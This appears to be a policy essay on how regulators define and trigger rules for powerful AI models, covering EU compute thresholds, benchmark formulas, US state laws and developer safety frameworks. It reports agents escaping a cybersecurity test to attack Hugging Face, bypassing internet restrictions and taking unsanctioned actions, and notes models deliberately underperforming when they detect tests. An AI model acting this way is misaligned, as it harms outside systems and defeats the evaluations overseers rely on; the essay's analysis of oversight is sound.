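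Suppose the European Commission counted every model within ten points of the leader on some index, and the best score rose by 15 points a year. A model that led with 150 points would be 15 points behind a year later and would no longer count, although it had not changed. The Commission accepts this consequence and expects the standard to rise as models improve.

A standard that rises as models improve keeps officials' attention on abilities nobody has dealt with before. But it may stop covering an older model even if that model can still help someone build a weapon.

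Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model is also presumed to have high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By the Commission's rule for estimating compute, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, and training it on 17 trillion tokens would use slightly more than 10²⁵.

Companies have to make this estimate before they start the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, so officials can learn of a model before it has been trained. A company may use forecasts of benchmark scores to argue that its model will be weaker than expected for its compute, but it has to supply the evidence and comply with the duties in the meantime. It can't avoid those duties by arguing that its safeguards make a powerful model harmless.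 The Commission decides whether to accept the company's argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the AI Act's threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The figure in the Act was still 10²⁵ in late July.

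*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If OpenAI released GPT-4 as a new model today, the Act would presume that it matched the most advanced models in the world, and OpenAI would have to show that it didn't.

### Measuring ability directly

The Act allows the Commission to add benchmarks to the compute test. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out one way to do this for the Commission's research service. They collected the scores of more than 30 models on four benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that best separates the models. The result was

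$$S=2.60M+3.27G+2.30L+1.98H-5.25$$

Here M is the score on a broad set of multiple-choice questions, G on difficult science questions, L on hard competition mathematics and H on short programming tasks, each between 0 and 1. The example threshold is 0.99, the value for GPT-4o. A model that scores 70% on M, 45% on G, 50% on L and 90% on H gets 0.97 and falls below the threshold. One more percentage point on the science questions would raise its total to 1.01 and put it in the regulated class.

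A perfect model would get 4.90, so the formula can't separate the leading models once they approach full marks. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend replacing such benchmarks and revising the threshold every six months. They also suggest that a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 and take one skilled person no more than three days to set up and run. The 50 physics calculations that Chandra and colleagues collected would easily meet the $1,000 limit, since running GPT-6 Astra on all of them cost only about $115, but having physicists read whole manuscripts would not.

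A benchmark score also doesn't measure how many people use a model. Another study for the Commission, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes counting users, because a model's biases matter more when many people use it.

### Ability that training compute misses

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. Some of these refine the model with further training, while others let it do more computation before it answers. More initial training still helps too, so compute still has some use as a guide.

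The EU's total includes the computation for later training and for generating artificial training data. A small amount of well-chosen later training may improve a model more than the same amount of initial training, so the total can still be a misleading measure of how powerful a model is. The total also excludes the computation a model does when people use it. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 used between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP on each ARC-AGI puzzle. At that rate, o3 would use 10²⁵ FLOP, the same amount as the training threshold, after 1,000 to 10,000 puzzles.

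Reasoning effort can greatly affect a model's performance even when its training stays the same. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on unfamiliar games at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort.

### A higher line in the United States

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers above that threshold whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027, takes a similar approach.

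A company can have a model that is presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law, where the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, without having a frontier model under California law, where the threshold is 10²⁶. According to Epoch AI figures that LexisNexis cites, the French company Mistral passed the EU threshold with its model Large 2. Schwab and colleagues place all of Mistral's models below the California threshold.

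A revenue test spares small firms duties they may be unable to meet, but it measures a company's size rather than its model's capability. A start-up with an extremely capable model and few customers would have lighter duties than a large company with a weaker model.

### Developers' thresholds for AI research

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A framework typically names a dangerous ability and the precautions the company will take once a model has it. The frameworks' thresholds for AI research are the closest thing in use to Razied's marker, because they concern what a model can contribute to science, though only in one field.

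| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Helps every researcher as much as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would | Fully automated AI research |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | Dramatically speeds up the growth of effective training compute |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Could replace any Google team working on AI, at a similar cost |

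OpenAI defines its lower threshold relative to what its researchers could do in 2024, so the standard doesn't change when a rival releases a better model. It is also easier to meet than the paper test, because a research engineer can be very useful without ever writing a correct paper alone. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement in November 2026, when the best models still failed most whole research projects.

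One sign that OpenAI's higher threshold has been reached is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is fairly easy to recognise, but only after the acceleration has lasted for months. The alternative sign, a superhuman research agent, could appear earlier, but somebody would have to judge whether the agent was superhuman.

The companies make these judgments themselves. Under the 2025 frameworks, OpenAI's leaders decided on the advice of a staff group, and Anthropic's chief executive decided with another senior officer. They often had to decide without clear test results. Bengio and colleagues describe companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

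A company can also change its own thresholds. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and, as Semafor reported, dropped its promise to pause development if safeguards fell behind. That September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators and for a waiver from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that much of what he wanted was already law in Europe.

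### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Aguirre wants governments to prevent companies from building AGI, so he needs to define what to prohibit. His definition uses three properties: autonomy (acting with little outside direction), generality (breadth and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He considers a system most dangerous when it has high levels of all three.

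His "full" AGI can do essentially all human cognitive tasks as well as the top experts, learn new skills, and apply its abilities in new fields. He admits that no individual person can do this. An AI one grade lower matches experts at most tasks and creates real knowledge, so a model that passed the textbook and paper tests would probably belong in that grade.

Such a model could still be what Aguirre calls a tool, because a tool can lack generality, as AlphaFold does, or autonomy, as a broad model does when it writes papers under a physicist's supervision. Like Razied, he hopes tools will speed up science. He makes an exception for AI research, because he thinks progress could accelerate out of control once AI systems match the people who build them.

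Requiring all three properties keeps many useful systems out of the prohibited class, but autonomy is easy to add. A company could put a supervised model in a harness that lets it run unattended for a week, which would move the system closer to that class without any new training.

Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computation used to train AI and to run it. The cap on running would limit systems that reason for a very long time. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties, and protect makers of more limited systems from that liability. Strict liability gives developers a reason to be careful beforehand. But the proposal does not rely on officials to score the properties in advance, so a court would often decide whether a system's autonomy was "high" only after someone had been harmed.

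President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes described commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company can set up all of these without deciding which systems are superintelligent.

Four days earlier, Washington had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with Beijing, which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". To set a joint limit, the two governments would need a definition precise enough that both would classify any given model the same way.

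### Running and marking the tests before release

A regulator could ask a developer for a textbook written by its model before allowing the model's release. GPT-5.5 wrote quickly enough for this, but a physicist reading ten pages an hour would need about nine working weeks to read the 3,527 pages that Woit downloaded. Experts could check a sample of passages for errors much sooner, but testing whether students can learn from the book would take most of a university term.

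The paper test is more practical. Agents had at most ten hours for each physics project that You et al. set. Many agents can work at once and the marking is automatic, so a first result could be ready within days.

But a developer may use a model for months before releasing it, so a test just before release comes late if the worry is that AI will speed up AI research. Companies estimate compute before training begins, which is a large advantage here.

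Experts would also have to agree on which attempts pass. On those projects, one AI reviewer passed 22% of Claude Opus 5.5's attempts and another passed 26% of the same attempts. If the law covered any model with a pass rate of at least 25%, it would cover Opus 5.5 under the second reviewer but not the first. Human judges can also change their minds or disagree. Oppenheim first called the *Physics Letters B* paper correct and found the flaw only later, and Woit disagrees with five physicists about whether OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof meets the terms of the problem.

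It would be even harder to agree on how good a textbook is. Two physicists can usually settle whether an equation is missing a term, but they may never agree on which explanation a beginner should read first. A regulator could avoid most of these disputes by grading only calculations or proofs that a computer can check, but it would then be testing the part of research that models already do best and missing the judgment needed to complete a whole project.

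### Training to the test and holding back

A company seeking publicity has a reason to train its model on the test, but the bigger problem for a law is that a company hoping to avoid regulation has a reason to make its model do badly.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers should not train models on the test questions, whether to raise or lower their scores, and statistical checks or whistleblowers might expose those who do. If officials use the same methods as the company and get a much higher score, the officials' score should count. The researchers also think a low score would hurt a company's reputation, because customers would take it as a sign of a poor model.

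Reputation gives less protection in a paper test, because a company could advertise theorems from its strongest internal model and submit a weaker one for assessment. OpenAI has already announced major proofs from a model it had not released. The score would also hurt the company only if customers saw it, but a test with published answers stops being useful once the next model trains on them. A regulator would need a steady supply of finished, unpublished research and would have to keep it secret.

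Deliberate failure is also hard to spot when models often fail anyway. Opus 5.5 failed nearly three quarters of its attempts at physics projects, so a few more failures would look normal. A developer could choose a low reasoning setting or a poor harness instead of training the model to do badly. Models may also underperform on purpose without being told to, since they increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

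### The 2026 pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, and in August it announced it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access during training, OpenAI paused most other work in which its most capable models used tools.

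The UK's AI Security Institute saw the same kind of trouble that two companies had seen in their own tests. Schwab and colleagues report that, in ten evaluation runs, the institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

Agents' skill at hacking and their unauthorised actions prompted these pauses, and none of them followed from a model writing a good paper. A rule based on the strict paper test would have given no warning, because the best model still completed only about a quarter of whole projects when You and colleagues published their results in November. The textbook test would also have given no warning, since GPT-5.5's manuscript had fallen well short of it in June.

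A looser rule would have applied earlier. OpenAI announced in May that a model had disproved a conjecture in geometry, which counts as novel research by most standards. Anyone who had chosen that as the threshold would have had about two months' notice. But OpenAI couldn't have predicted from the disproof that agents would break into another company's computers, so it wouldn't have known from this result to secure its test environment.

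Tests of cyber ability gave a more useful warning than compute did. Before the summer, Anthropic had limited its model Claude Mythos to vetted partners because of the model's ability to attack software. Tens of models pass the compute threshold, so regulators can't use it to tell which of them will attack something.

Governments are mostly set up to react after such events. In the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions concern how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

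### The case for watching science anyway

Supporters of Razied's marker can answer that other measures depend much more on what companies choose to reveal. Outsiders can read a paper, but they can't see how much compute a company used or how often its agents needed help. When OpenAI managers claimed that GPT-5 had solved open problems, mathematicians soon pointed out that it had only located existing solutions. OpenAI also had to withdraw three of its 722 manuscripts within a day. A company may fool a journal once, but it can't easily keep publishing false discoveries while thousands of specialists try to build on them.

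Judging a model by its scientific output works best where people can check results quickly and care enough to do so. If a minor topic already has hundreds of adequate papers, people may not look closely at another one. A company can also keep its best results private, especially if they concern AI.

The supporters' better argument is that scientific work is close to automating AI research. To finish a physics project, an agent has to plan over a long period, write programs, notice suspicious results and abandon a bad approach. AI researchers need all of these skills, and several also help hackers. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* attributes Mythos's strength in cybersecurity to its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. A model that suddenly became reliable at whole research projects would probably have become more capable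 in dangerous areas too, though one that only got better at proofs might not have.

That makes scientific output more useful as a reason to investigate a model than as the sole trigger for legal duties. The EU could already use it this way under an existing procedure. If a model below 10²⁵ FLOP began to produce sound papers without help, the scientific panel could alert the Commission, which could designate the model after considering its autonomy, the tools it can use and how many people use it. This would not require agreement on an exact pass mark for papers. But if the developer kept the model for its own research and never put it on the market, the Commission might have no power to act.
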